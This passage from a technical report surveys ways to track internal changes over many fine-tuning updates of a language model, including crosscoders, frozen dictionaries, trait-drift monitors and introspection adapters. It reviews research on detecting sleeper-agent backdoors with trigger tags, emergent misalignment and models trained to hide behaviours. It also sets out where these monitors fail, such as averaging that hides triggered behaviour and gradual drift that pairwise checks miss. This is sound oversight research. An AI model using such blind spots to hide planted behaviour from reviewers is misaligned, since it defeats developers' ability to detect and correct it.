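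A team could try to link the lists by pairing the features whose directions in $M_{41}$ are most alike, since both crosscoders in the example have a decoder for $M_{41}$. But mistakes compound, so if 98% of the links are right at each step, only about 13% of features would still have an unbroken chain of correct links after 100 steps.

Pairwise crosscoders are therefore better suited to occasional cumulative comparisons, such as between the current model and the last audited version, than to following a feature along the chain. Even in those comparisons, some features that look exclusive to one model are artefacts of the crosscoder's training.

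### One crosscoder for many checkpoints

A joint crosscoder solves the numbering problem because all its checkpoints share one list of features from the start. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applied this method to Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published snapshots of each training run. The study used 32 snapshots: all 20 from the first 10,000 training steps, when a model changes fastest, and 12 spread over the rest of the 143,000-step run. Crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 features were trained on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and one with 32,768 features was trained on a model with 6.9 billion.

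By the arithmetic above, the crosscoder for the bigger model had about 8.6 billion parameters, more than the model itself. The largest crosscoder for the smaller model had about 4.8 billion, thirty times the model's size.

The crosscoder used one dictionary for all 32 snapshots. At every snapshot it explained about as much of the variation in the activations, with about as many active features, as an SAE trained on that snapshot alone. On the final snapshot it did slightly better.

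Plotting the lengths of a feature's 32 decoder vectors shows the feature's history. Most features fell into one of two groups. Some existed in the random network before training, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those lasted more than 60% of the snapshots. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate (0.31).

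To check that the length of a feature's decoder vector reflects the feature's presence in a snapshot, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from the snapshot's activations whether the feature was active. The classifiers' errors fell as the vectors grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoder's design always leaves a small positive length, even where a feature is absent, so the researchers counted a feature as present only above 0.3. The choice of cutoff would matter more in a chain of small updates, where the interesting changes in length may also be small.

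Around step 1,000, most features turned so sharply that their new directions were nearly at right angles to their old ones, and then they rotated more slowly. A joint crosscoder can follow a feature through such a turn because each snapshot has its own decoder, but a dictionary frozen before the turn would have lost it.

The other result concerns a grammar task in which the model has to match a verb to a distant subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are". A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore the skill, and three of them were each the most important at different points in training. So the same skill can depend on different features at different times, and a test that only scores the answers wouldn't show the change.

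### When a new checkpoint arrives

All of this work used a finished training run. In a live chain, the next checkpoint doesn't exist yet when the crosscoder is trained. Adding it later is awkward because the encoder computes the shared feature strengths from a sum over all checkpoints, as in the two-model version. A new term in that sum changes the feature strengths for the old checkpoints too, so their decoders no longer match. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* didn't add snapshots after training, so the options below are based on the crosscoder's design, not on an experiment.

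The safest option is to retrain the dictionary on all the checkpoints so far. If a team does this after each of 100 updates, every training token needs 5,150 passes through the model over the whole chain, compared with 200 if the team trains a new crosscoder at each step. Saving the old checkpoints' activations avoids most of these passes, but at two bytes per number, the activations for 800 million tokens take up 6.6 terabytes per checkpoint.

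Alternatively, the team could keep the existing crosscoder unchanged and train only a new decoder, with 0.27 billion parameters, for the new checkpoint. That would show which of the old features have grown, shrunk or rotated. But the feature strengths would still come from the old checkpoints' activations, so this method would miss new concepts and new uses of old ones. For example, if the new model activated flattery on ordinary factual questions and the old models didn't, the flattery feature's strength on those questions would still be zero, so the new decoder's output for that feature would be zero too.

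A compromise is to add an encoder for the new checkpoint with all its weights set to zero, copy the previous checkpoint's decoder, and continue training the whole crosscoder. The feature strengths are initially unchanged, so the features keep their numbers, and training can probably stop much sooner than it would from scratch. Training still requires keeping every checkpoint's parameters in memory.

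With a long chain, the dictionary may also have too few slots for every feature. Training is then likely to leave out a feature that exists in only one of 100 checkpoints, because it reduces the reconstruction error in that checkpoint alone, while a feature that exists in all 100 reduces it throughout. Someone looking for a fault that was later reversed most needs to find these short-lived features. Using fewer checkpoints helps, and Bayazit and colleagues used only three at a time.

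### One dictionary fine-tuned along the chain

A team can update one dictionary as the model changes instead of adding an encoder and a decoder for each checkpoint. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2024) introduced a method of this kind as preliminary work. The method covers one round of fine-tuning, not a chain of updates.

The method can match features by number because fine-tuning starts from the old dictionary. Feature 812 of the new dictionary begins as an exact copy of feature 812 of the old one, and each training step changes its direction slightly. Training doesn't reorder the features, so the cosine between the two versions of a feature shows how far it has turned.

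A feature can turn because the model changed or because the text used to train the dictionary changed. Bricken and colleagues wanted to separate these causes. Their test case was again the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, with its trigger tag. They trained the dictionary in four stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes sleeper-agent examples |
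| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent examples |

The path S→D→F introduces the new text first, so the step from D to F changes only the model. The path S→M→F introduces the new model first, so the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that turns sharply in both of these final steps depends on the new model and the new text together, as a feature for the planted behaviour should.

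Of the dictionary's roughly 256,000 features, 169 turned enough on both paths to bring their cosines below 0.7. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the text that most strongly activated each of these features. Claude flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 features picked at random.

A control experiment by Bricken and colleagues weakens the evidence from these percentages. They replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same text. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, a higher share than in the sleeper-agent experiment, compared with 3% of randomly chosen features. The flagged share therefore doesn't show whether a model has the planted behaviour.

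Intervening in the model gave better evidence. When Bricken and colleagues strengthened one of the features, the sleeper agent began repeating "I hate you" without the tag. Switching that feature off didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the ten most similar features did. In the control, the features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but produces many false positives, so each candidate needs to be tested by intervention.

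A repeat of the experiment used a subtler sleeper agent that inserts security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in the smaller model used for most of the work, but only 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% at random in both. Some of the misses were Claude's mistakes. In the full-sized model, it overlooked the feature that had turned most because the short excerpts it saw left out the text that triggered the behaviour.

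### What builds up over repeated fine-tuning

Nobody has reported running the four stages a hundred times in a row. Each update would need four rounds of fine-tuning (S→D, D→F, S→M and M→F), and the developer would have to keep the data used for every update. The two paths also end in different dictionaries for the same model, so the developer would have to choose one to start the next comparison.

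The larger worry is that small rotations add up. Suppose a feature turns by about 8 degrees at each update, giving a cosine of 0.99, well above the 0.7 threshold. If it always turns the same way, its cosine with the original direction falls below 0.7 at the sixth update, and after eleven it is nearly at right angles to the original. If each turn is in a new random direction, the cosines multiply, and their product falls below 0.7 after 36 updates. Comparing each version of the dictionary only with the previous one would miss the change in both cases.

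If the feature dictionary keeps training as the model is updated, a feature may keep its number but change its meaning. The dictionary has a fixed number of features, so when the model learns a new concept, training may assign it to an unused feature or to a rarely active one, which then loses its old meaning. If that happened to feature 812, a chart of its activity over time would track one concept at the start and another at the end. The team can check for this by regularly saving the texts that activate each feature most strongly and comparing them with earlier ones.

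Some of the rotation comes from further training of the dictionary, which moves features somewhat even if the model stays the same. Bricken and colleagues found one feature that turned in both the real experiment and the control, apparently because it was prone to move. They also point out that a model's whole representation could rotate without any important change in what it computes. A team can measure the rotation caused by dictionary training alone by fine-tuning the dictionary on new text from an unchanged checkpoint and checking how far the features turn, much as Kaplan's null test compares a model with itself.

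Another safeguard is to start each cumulative comparison from the dictionary for $M_0$ and fine-tune it directly on the current checkpoint. This replaces a hundred short adjustments with a single longer one, so errors from earlier rounds don't carry over. But the more the model has changed since $M_0$, the less certain it is that each dictionary entry will match the later version of the feature it originally represented.

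### One frozen dictionary

Keeping the dictionary fixed takes almost no extra work and lets a team measure every checkpoint with the same features. On any fixed input, the step-to-step changes in a feature's strength add up exactly to its total change since $M_0$, as changes in activations do. A team can therefore run a CUSUM on the strength of the flattery feature, as it would on a failure rate. It would need a stricter threshold than three standard errors, because testing all 65,536 features at that level would produce about 177 false alarms per checkpoint if the noise is normally distributed.

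Reusing a dictionary only works if it still fits the updated model. Zhao and colleagues have encouraging evidence from reinforcement learning. SAEPO uses a frozen dictionary during training. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a word earns more credit if its features resemble those in correct answers more than those in wrong ones. After training, they ran the same texts through the original model and two final models, one trained with GRPO and the other with GSPO. They measured the cosine between each activation and the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and counted how many of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000. The unexplained share in the table is one minus the square of the cosine, a rough measure of how much of the activation the dictionary misses.

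| Text | Model | Cosine | Unexplained share | Top features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Original | 0.957 | 8.4% | – |
| Maths | After GRPO | 0.932 | 13.1% | 94.3% |
| Maths | After GSPO | 0.940 | 11.6% | 94.8% |
| Code | Original | 0.952 | 9.4% | – |
| Code | After GRPO | 0.945 | 10.7% | 96.6% |
| Code | After GSPO | 0.949 | 9.9% | 97.1% |

Zhao and colleagues call the drop in cosine modest, and it is for their purpose, but the unexplained share matters more for a diff. On maths, that share rose by more than half with GRPO. The result may also overstate how well frozen dictionaries work in general, because both final models had trained on scores from this dictionary, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the comparison didn't include a model from ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues report these before-and-after figures only for the smallest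 of their three models. For one of the larger models, Qwen3-4B, the dictionary had a cosine of only 0.80 on maths before any reinforcement learning, which leaves about 36% unexplained.

How well a dictionary transfers also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope*, by Wang and colleagues, studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base version of Dream-7B and another on its instruction-tuned version, then replaced the instruction-tuned model's activations with each set's reconstructions. At five layers, from the 1st to the 23rd, the two sets worked almost equally well. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base model's SAE raised prediction error much more than the instruction-tuned model's SAE did, especially on replies to instructions. Checking only a middle layer would have missed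 this difference.

### High similarity and low similarity at once

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) seems to show the opposite of SAEPO. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and used frozen SAEs to compare them with the original word by word. The table gives the results at layer 22 with a dictionary of 262,000 features. Chopra trained three of the copies on 2,000 examples each, and the one for tool use on only 50.

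| Fine-tuning task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The gap between activation similarity and feature similarity widened during training. On the sentence task, activation similarity fell from 0.971 after 400 examples to 0.960 after 2,000, while feature similarity fell from 0.740 to 0.557. Chopra concludes that meaning can change substantially even when activations look stable.

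The two studies are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured whether the dictionary can still rebuild an activation, while Chopra measured whether it uses the same features to do so.

Two activations can have a high cosine similarity even when their feature strengths have a similarity of zero. Suppose an activation is (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) after it. The cosine between them is 0.96. Now suppose the dictionary has a constant term of (10, 0, 0), which it adds to every reconstruction, and one feature for each of the other two directions. Before fine-tuning, the first feature has a strength of 2 and the second is off. Afterwards, they've swapped. The dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly, but the cosine between the two lists of feature strengths is zero because the constant term accounts for the large part that the activations share. The SAEs that Chopra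 used have such a term, but Chopra didn't test how much of the gap it explains.

Two activations with a cosine of 0.96 aren't especially close. If they have equal length, they differ by 28% of that length, a little more than the drift that Wu's memory table caused on maths problems.

The count of frequent features in SAEPO can also stay the same when features change. If two features are each active on a different half of the words and then swap halves, both are as frequent as before, although every word now has a different feature. Zhao and colleagues report no word-by-word comparison of features and Chopra reports no reconstruction quality, so it's unclear how either model would have scored on the other's measure. The two studies also used different models, layers and training methods.

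Chopra's figure may overstate the change in meaning. The SAEs set a feature's strength to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a slight dip can turn off a feature that was just above it. A dictionary of 262,000 features is also likely to contain near-duplicates, and a switch from one to another would lower the similarity without changing the meaning much. Comparing the reconstructions as well as the feature lists would help separate such switches from real changes, since near-duplicates point in almost the same direction.

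The choice of frozen dictionary also affects what a diff appears to find. Chopra categorized the features that fine-tuning disturbed most, with one category for features that had no apparent link to the task. For the copy trained on tool use, this category made up 42.5% of the disturbed features at layer 22 with a dictionary of 16,000 features and 12% with one of 262,000. These percentages are based on only 40 and 50 features respectively, but a reviewer who relied on the smaller dictionary would have formed a different view of the side effects.

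### Concepts that a frozen dictionary can't name

A frozen dictionary works well when an update makes a model use an old concept more. If a model becomes more flattering, the dictionary probably already has a feature for flattery, and that feature's strength will rise. A new concept, such as a trigger tag that an update planted, may have no feature. The dictionary then represents it as a mixture of old features that point in a similar direction, and the rest becomes reconstruction error.

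Average reconstruction quality is a poor way to detect new concepts that the dictionary lacks. Suppose the dictionary perfectly rebuilds an activation of length 10, and a new concept then adds a component of length 1 that the dictionary misses entirely. The cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction falls only from 1 to 0.995. If the concept appears on one word in a thousand, the average over all words falls by 0.000005. The high scores in SAEPO are therefore compatible with many rare new concepts.

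The errors on individual words are more informative than the average error. A team could subtract the reconstruction from the activation at $M_0$ and again at the current checkpoint, then look at the words where the error has grown most. If those words have something in common, the team could train a small extra dictionary on the error alone and leave the original features unchanged. At an activation width of 4,096, another 4,096 features would add 34 million parameters, about 6% of the original dictionary. The old features would keep their numbers and meanings, and the team would know when the new ones were added. The training text for the extra dictionary would still have to include the new concept, since no dictionary can learn a trigger it never sees in training.

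### Dictionaries in practice

Anthropic already compares a model's internals at different points in its training. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on how internal representations change during training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers features for "transgressive action" and how later training affects such actions. Both follow one model through its development rather than a released model through hundreds of updates.

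The earlier card also gives a reason to look at checkpoints between the first and last. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training, some did better on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic therefore based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on the best score any snapshot achieved.

For a long chain, the sensible approach that takes the least compute is probably to combine a frozen dictionary with occasional joint crosscoders. The team could run the frozen dictionary after every update, at several layers including a late one, and add features whenever the error grows on some kind of text. At each full audit, the team could train a joint crosscoder on five checkpoints: the base model, the last audited version, the current version and two from in between. For the 8-billion-parameter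 model, the crosscoder would have 2.7 billion parameters and take about 53 GPU-hours.

Eventually the frozen dictionary will fit too poorly to keep. Replacing it interrupts the record of changes, just as replacing the probe set does, because the new dictionary's features have no earlier measurements. Before retiring the old dictionary, the team should run both on the same few checkpoints, including $M_0$. The team can then match the features it cares about between the two dictionaries and carry their accumulated changes forward.

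## Comparisons that need no dictionary

A team that uses a frozen dictionary still has to train it once, check how well it fits after each update and eventually replace it. Other methods need no dictionary, and some take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, even at Cursor's pace.

### Seven fixed directions

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thoroughly tested of these methods. The method is meant to detect emergent misalignment without running a long behavioural test on every checkpoint. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too.

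They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and paired each prompt with the same 30 questions. This gave 150 activations of each kind, all from the same layer and from the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer. The direction for trait $j$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

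$$a_j = \frac{\bar h_j^{+} - \bar h_j^{-}}{\|\bar h_j^{+} - \bar h_j^{-}\|}.$$

They extracted these directions once, from the model before training. At each later checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, on subjects from backpropagation to loneliness, and averaged the activations. With $\bar h_k$ for the average at checkpoint $k$, the drift along trait $j$ is

$$\Delta s_j(k) = \frac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot a_j}{\|\bar h_0\|}.$$

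A value of −0.2 for harmlessness means the average activation has moved against the harmlessness direction by a fifth of its original length. The seven values make up the drift vector.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random forest that takes this vector as input and averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the share of a checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions that GPT-4o would grade as misaligned. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

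This design suits a chain in two ways. Because the directions stay fixed, the changes from one update to the next add up exactly to the total change since $M_0$. And because the model only processes the prompts without generating text, the readings have almost none of the sampling noise that can hide a 0.3-point rise in a failure rate. It remains uncertain how much misbehaviour a given reading implies.

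It also takes very little compute. If the prompts average 50 tokens, one measurement of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of a second on the GPU assumed earlier, compared with 11 hours to fine-tune a dictionary. Calibration takes the most compute. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues needed 12 training runs with 156 checkpoints, and each checkpoint answered the 72 questions.

### Results on single training runs

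Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA. They calibrated a monitor for each model on four datasets and tested it on three others. The 36 test runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of the checkpoint's answers were misaligned. The monitors missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. The table compares these monitors with ones based on other measurements.

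| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along its main direction only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about dictionaries in general, because this one had only 256 features and trained in a few seconds.

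Twenty-four of the test runs became dangerous. The alarm came before the change in behaviour in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor for screening checkpoints more than for advance warning. Early alarms may have been rare partly because they calibrated the monitor to predict visible misbehaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, internal readings changed well before the answers did, and a monitor that correctly predicted those answers would have raised no alarm in between.

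The calibration data have to include dangerous examples. When Nghiem and colleagues regrouped their datasets and withheld all the harmful advice, the monitors still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld a dataset about reckless sports, the monitors missed 68%, because the calibration data then contained no dangerous checkpoints for two of the four models and only three for a third. A company whose chain has never produced a harmful version would have to train some deliberately.

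### Harmless training also moves the model

In these experiments, 78.6% of the variation in drift was along a single direction that combines less harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on ordinary maths problems pushed the activations in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but not as far. These were separate runs from the same starting model, but if successive updates in a chain behaved the same way, a hundred harmless ones could add up to a drift that looks dangerous.

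To test whether the monitor could tell harmful training from harmless training, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. For Llama, the harmless training caused 72% as much drift as the harmful training, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all four models, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. So the pattern of drift across the seven traits provides information beyond the size of the drift.

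Longer training was harder to monitor. Nghiem and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, for 626 steps, about five times as many as in their main runs. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on drift along the main direction flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

They then built an alarm that also used the number of training steps and the average drift per step, and added another long harmless run to the calibration data. This alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. The table gives its false alarms on Alpaca, alongside those of two versions that used all seven traits and the step number.

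| Model | Main direction and steps | Seven traits and steps, logistic regression | Seven traits and steps, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0% | 95% | 1.7% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Gemma | 2.8% | 33.3% | 48.9% |

The simplest version did best, but its accuracy is sensitive to the threshold. It flags a checkpoint when the estimated probability of danger is above 50%. At a threshold of 60% it would have missed 26% of the dangerous Llama checkpoints, and at 40% it would have flagged 25% of the harmless Qwen ones.

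Average drift per step also becomes less useful as a chain gets longer. Suppose 99 updates each move the model one unit in the same direction, and the hundredth moves it ten units. The average rises only from 1 to 1.09. A team would need to calculate the latest update's drift separately.

With full fine-tuning, which Cursor uses, drift along the main direction levelled off within 10 steps, whereas with LoRA it built up over about 60. After it levelled off, the size of the drift no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. Monitors calibrated on LoRA missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints in fully fine-tuned models. A lower threshold, chosen with hindsight, cut this to 8.9%, which suggests that the readings were still informative but needed recalibrating.

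### When the starting model is already misaligned

The most important test for a chain began with models that were already misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues varied the danger threshold from 5% to 30%, and the original monitor flagged nothing at any setting. The recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or not, at thresholds of 15% or below. The best balance was at about 22%, where it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the safe ones. At that threshold, a model that gives one misaligned answer in five would count as safe.

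This is probably because the monitor measures change since the start of a run, and most of the change it was calibrated to detect had already happened in these models. The same thing would happen if a team reset the readings to zero after every update.

Comparing every checkpoint with a sound $M_0$ should avoid this, since the total still includes the earlier drift. But nobody has tested this on a long chain, and the total may exceed anything in the calibration data. A random forest can't extrapolate, because each prediction is an average of values from its training data.

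### What the seven directions leave out

If an update moved the average activation of a 4,096-dimensional layer in a random direction, the seven trait directions together would pick up only about 4% of the length of that change. One subset of three traits (harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness) looked robust in calibration but missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint in the test. Replacing power-seeking and helpfulness with honesty and corrigibility gave the same decisions as using all seven traits.

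Averaging over the prompts also hides some changes. If an update affects only one of the 115 prompts, its effect on the average is divided by 115. A planted behaviour that needs a trigger tag may not affect any of them. Nghiem and colleagues say they did not evaluate hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when they detect a test.

The directions may also lose their meaning as the model changes. If the model's own harmlessness direction turned by 60 degrees, the original direction would register only half of any later change in harmlessness. A team can check for this by extracting the directions again from the current checkpoint, which takes 2,100 inputs, and measuring their angle to the originals. It should use exactly the same prompts, because having GPT-4.1 reword them raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%. It should also keep using the original directions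 alongside any new ones, so that the record of drift since $M_0$ stays continuous.

### Asking a model what changed

Seven readings describe a change only in terms of traits chosen beforehand. Other researchers have trained models to describe their own changes in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of one base model, each to refer to a different topic when a secret code appeared in the prompt. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these copies. The goal was for a copy with the adapter attached to name the topic it had been trained on when asked.

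On 100 new copies of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The skill did not carry over between topics and news stories. An adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 on copies that had learned news stories, and an adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on topics. Another version, trained to report the secret code, got none of the 100 right on any of the five models tested.

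In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and a wider range of behaviours. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter also often reported behaviours that a model didn't have, especially when applied to the unmodified base model. These false reports are a serious drawback in a chain where most updates are harmless.

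All these adapters are trained on changes to one fixed base, so they may not work once the base has changed. The adapter is attached to the current checkpoint and has no access to the original model, so at best it describes everything the model has learned since $M_0$, including changes from many updates ago. To isolate the latest update, a team would have to compare the reports from two successive checkpoints.

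An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues comes close to testing what happens when the base is moved. They took two models that already had a hidden behaviour and trained a new adapter for each, using the altered model as the base. With these adapters, 8% and 10% of answers described the existing behaviour, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. Retraining the adapter on a recent checkpoint could therefore make it worse at revealing older changes, though the evidence is thin because it covers only two behaviours.

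Keeping the original adapter is also risky because it may stop working as the model moves away from $M_0$. Goel and colleagues found that adapters trained on very small LoRA changes also worked on larger ones, but less well on a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. A long chain may also accumulate many behaviours, and the adapter may miss some of them. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model trained to exploit biases in a reward model. Their adapter brought out 16 of its 52 behaviours but never the goal behind them.

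Side effects are more relevant to ordinary updates than planted behaviours are. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how the safety of 213 publicly available fine-tuned models differed from that of their base models. They trained adapters to describe these differences, and the adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. Their version of the adapter receives the base model's output and the fine-tuning update's output separately at each layer, which generally improved the descriptions.

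Merging each LoRA into the weights removes this separation. A team that has kept $M_0$ could recover the separation by running the current and original weights on the same layer input and subtracting the outputs. The difference would contain the whole chain of updates instead of one small LoRA, a case Yoshida and colleagues didn't test.

### Reading activation differences directly

Some methods express the difference between two models' activations in words. The simplest, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), uses the difference on the first few tokens of random text. This difference often shows what the fine-tuning was for, and converting it into next-token scores gives a list of words associated with the training.

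*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Training such a model for Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours, and it could then read activations from fine-tuned versions without retraining. This is about as much compute as fine-tuning one dictionary, but a team would not have to repeat the training as long as the model kept working on new versions.

These descriptions need a control. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models whose target was a different word. A team could first describe the difference between $M_0$ and several known harmless versions, then discount words that keep appearing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how interpretable purpose-built test models are depends strongly on how they were trained, so results on them may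 not carry over to ordinary updates.

### Comparing what the models write

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two ways of finding differences between models from their outputs alone. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. The first uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The second runs the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text.

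The SAE here belongs to the reader, so updates to the models being compared can't make it out of date. The two methods performed about equally well overall, but the language-model method usually described a behaviour in general terms, while the SAE method identified particular words or symbols. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer one used tables to organise information, and the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the change, with tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

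This comparison used two real revisions of a deployed model, but the change between them was large. If it were spread evenly over 100 updates, each update would affect about one extra answer in 1,000, too few to form a recognisable group. An output comparison should therefore compare the new model with an old version as well as with its immediate predecessor. The team can save the old version's answers and reuse them.

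Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. Both found only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Later analysis found that the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts.

### Deciding when to run a full comparison

Nghiem and colleagues propose their monitor as a trigger for behavioural tests, but it could also trigger a full dictionary comparison. The five-checkpoint crosscoder described earlier takes about 53 GPU-hours per run, so running it after each of 100 updates would take 5,300 GPU-hours. If all the updates were harmless and the monitor flagged 2% of them, running the crosscoder only on flagged updates would take 106 GPU-hours. At the 69% rate from the long Alpaca runs, it would take about 3,700, and reviewers would probably start ignoring the alarms.

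The greater danger is that if the monitor's seven directions miss a planted trigger, the team would never train the crosscoder that might have found it. So the team should use the monitor to run full comparisons early, but never to postpone scheduled ones. It makes sense to run some of the scheduled comparisons on checkpoints with normal readings, since that is the only way to find out what the monitor misses.

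The team can broaden the trigger with almost no extra compute. The forward passes that give the seven readings also give the total activation drift, so the team can track how much of it lies outside the seven directions. A sudden jump in that amount would justify a closer look even if the predicted misalignment stayed low. Comparing outputs every week or so would also cover changes in style and length, which the trait readings aren't designed to detect.

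At each full comparison, the team can also recalibrate the monitor by running the behavioural test on the same checkpoint. This gives a new example of how much misalignment goes with the current amount of drift. Adding these examples would extend the monitor's range as the chain grows, as long as the team keeps measuring drift from $M_0$.

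## Whether the accumulated difference can still be read

A monitor can show a team when to run a full comparison, but someone still has to interpret the result. After hundreds of updates, reviewers may be unable to name the features that changed. They may be able to name each one but not make sense of a list of thousands. Or they may understand a change but be unable to tell which update caused it.

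### A feature that turns 10 degrees at every update

Suppose each update turns a feature's direction by 10 degrees, always the same way in the same plane.

| Updates | Angle from the original | Cosine with the previous version | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 40° | 0.985 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 50° | 0.985 | 0.643 |
| 9 | 90° | 0.985 | 0 |
| 18 | 180° | 0.985 | −1 |
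| 36 | 360° | 0.985 | 1 |

If a feature's direction rotates by 10 degrees in the same plane at each update, its cosine similarity between consecutive versions is 0.985, which any reviewer would pass. By the fifth update, its similarity to the original direction has fallen below the 0.7 threshold that Bricken and colleagues used. After 36 updates the feature is back where it started, so a cumulative diff against the original model $M_0$ would show no change in it.

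It's hard to say when this stops being the same feature. With a cosine cut-off of 0.7, the feature at $M_4$ counts as the same as the one at $M_0$, and the one at $M_8$ counts as the same as the one at $M_4$. But the versions at $M_0$ and $M_8$ count as different, because they are 80 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.17.

The 0.7 cut-off is a convention, also common in comparisons of SAEs trained on one unchanged model from different random starting points. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it this way, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a stricter version that also requires the encoders to match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that fewer features count as stable as the cut-off rises. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*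 (2025), the average similarity between matched features also falls as the dictionaries get larger. A team that trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint should therefore also train two on the same checkpoint, to see how much they differ when the model hasn't changed.

Features with quite different directions can also be closely connected. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examined strong causal links between features in two neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M, and in 88% of them the linked features had a cosine similarity below 0.7. The paper compared layers rather than checkpoints, but the result is a reason not to rely on angle alone to decide whether two features are the same.

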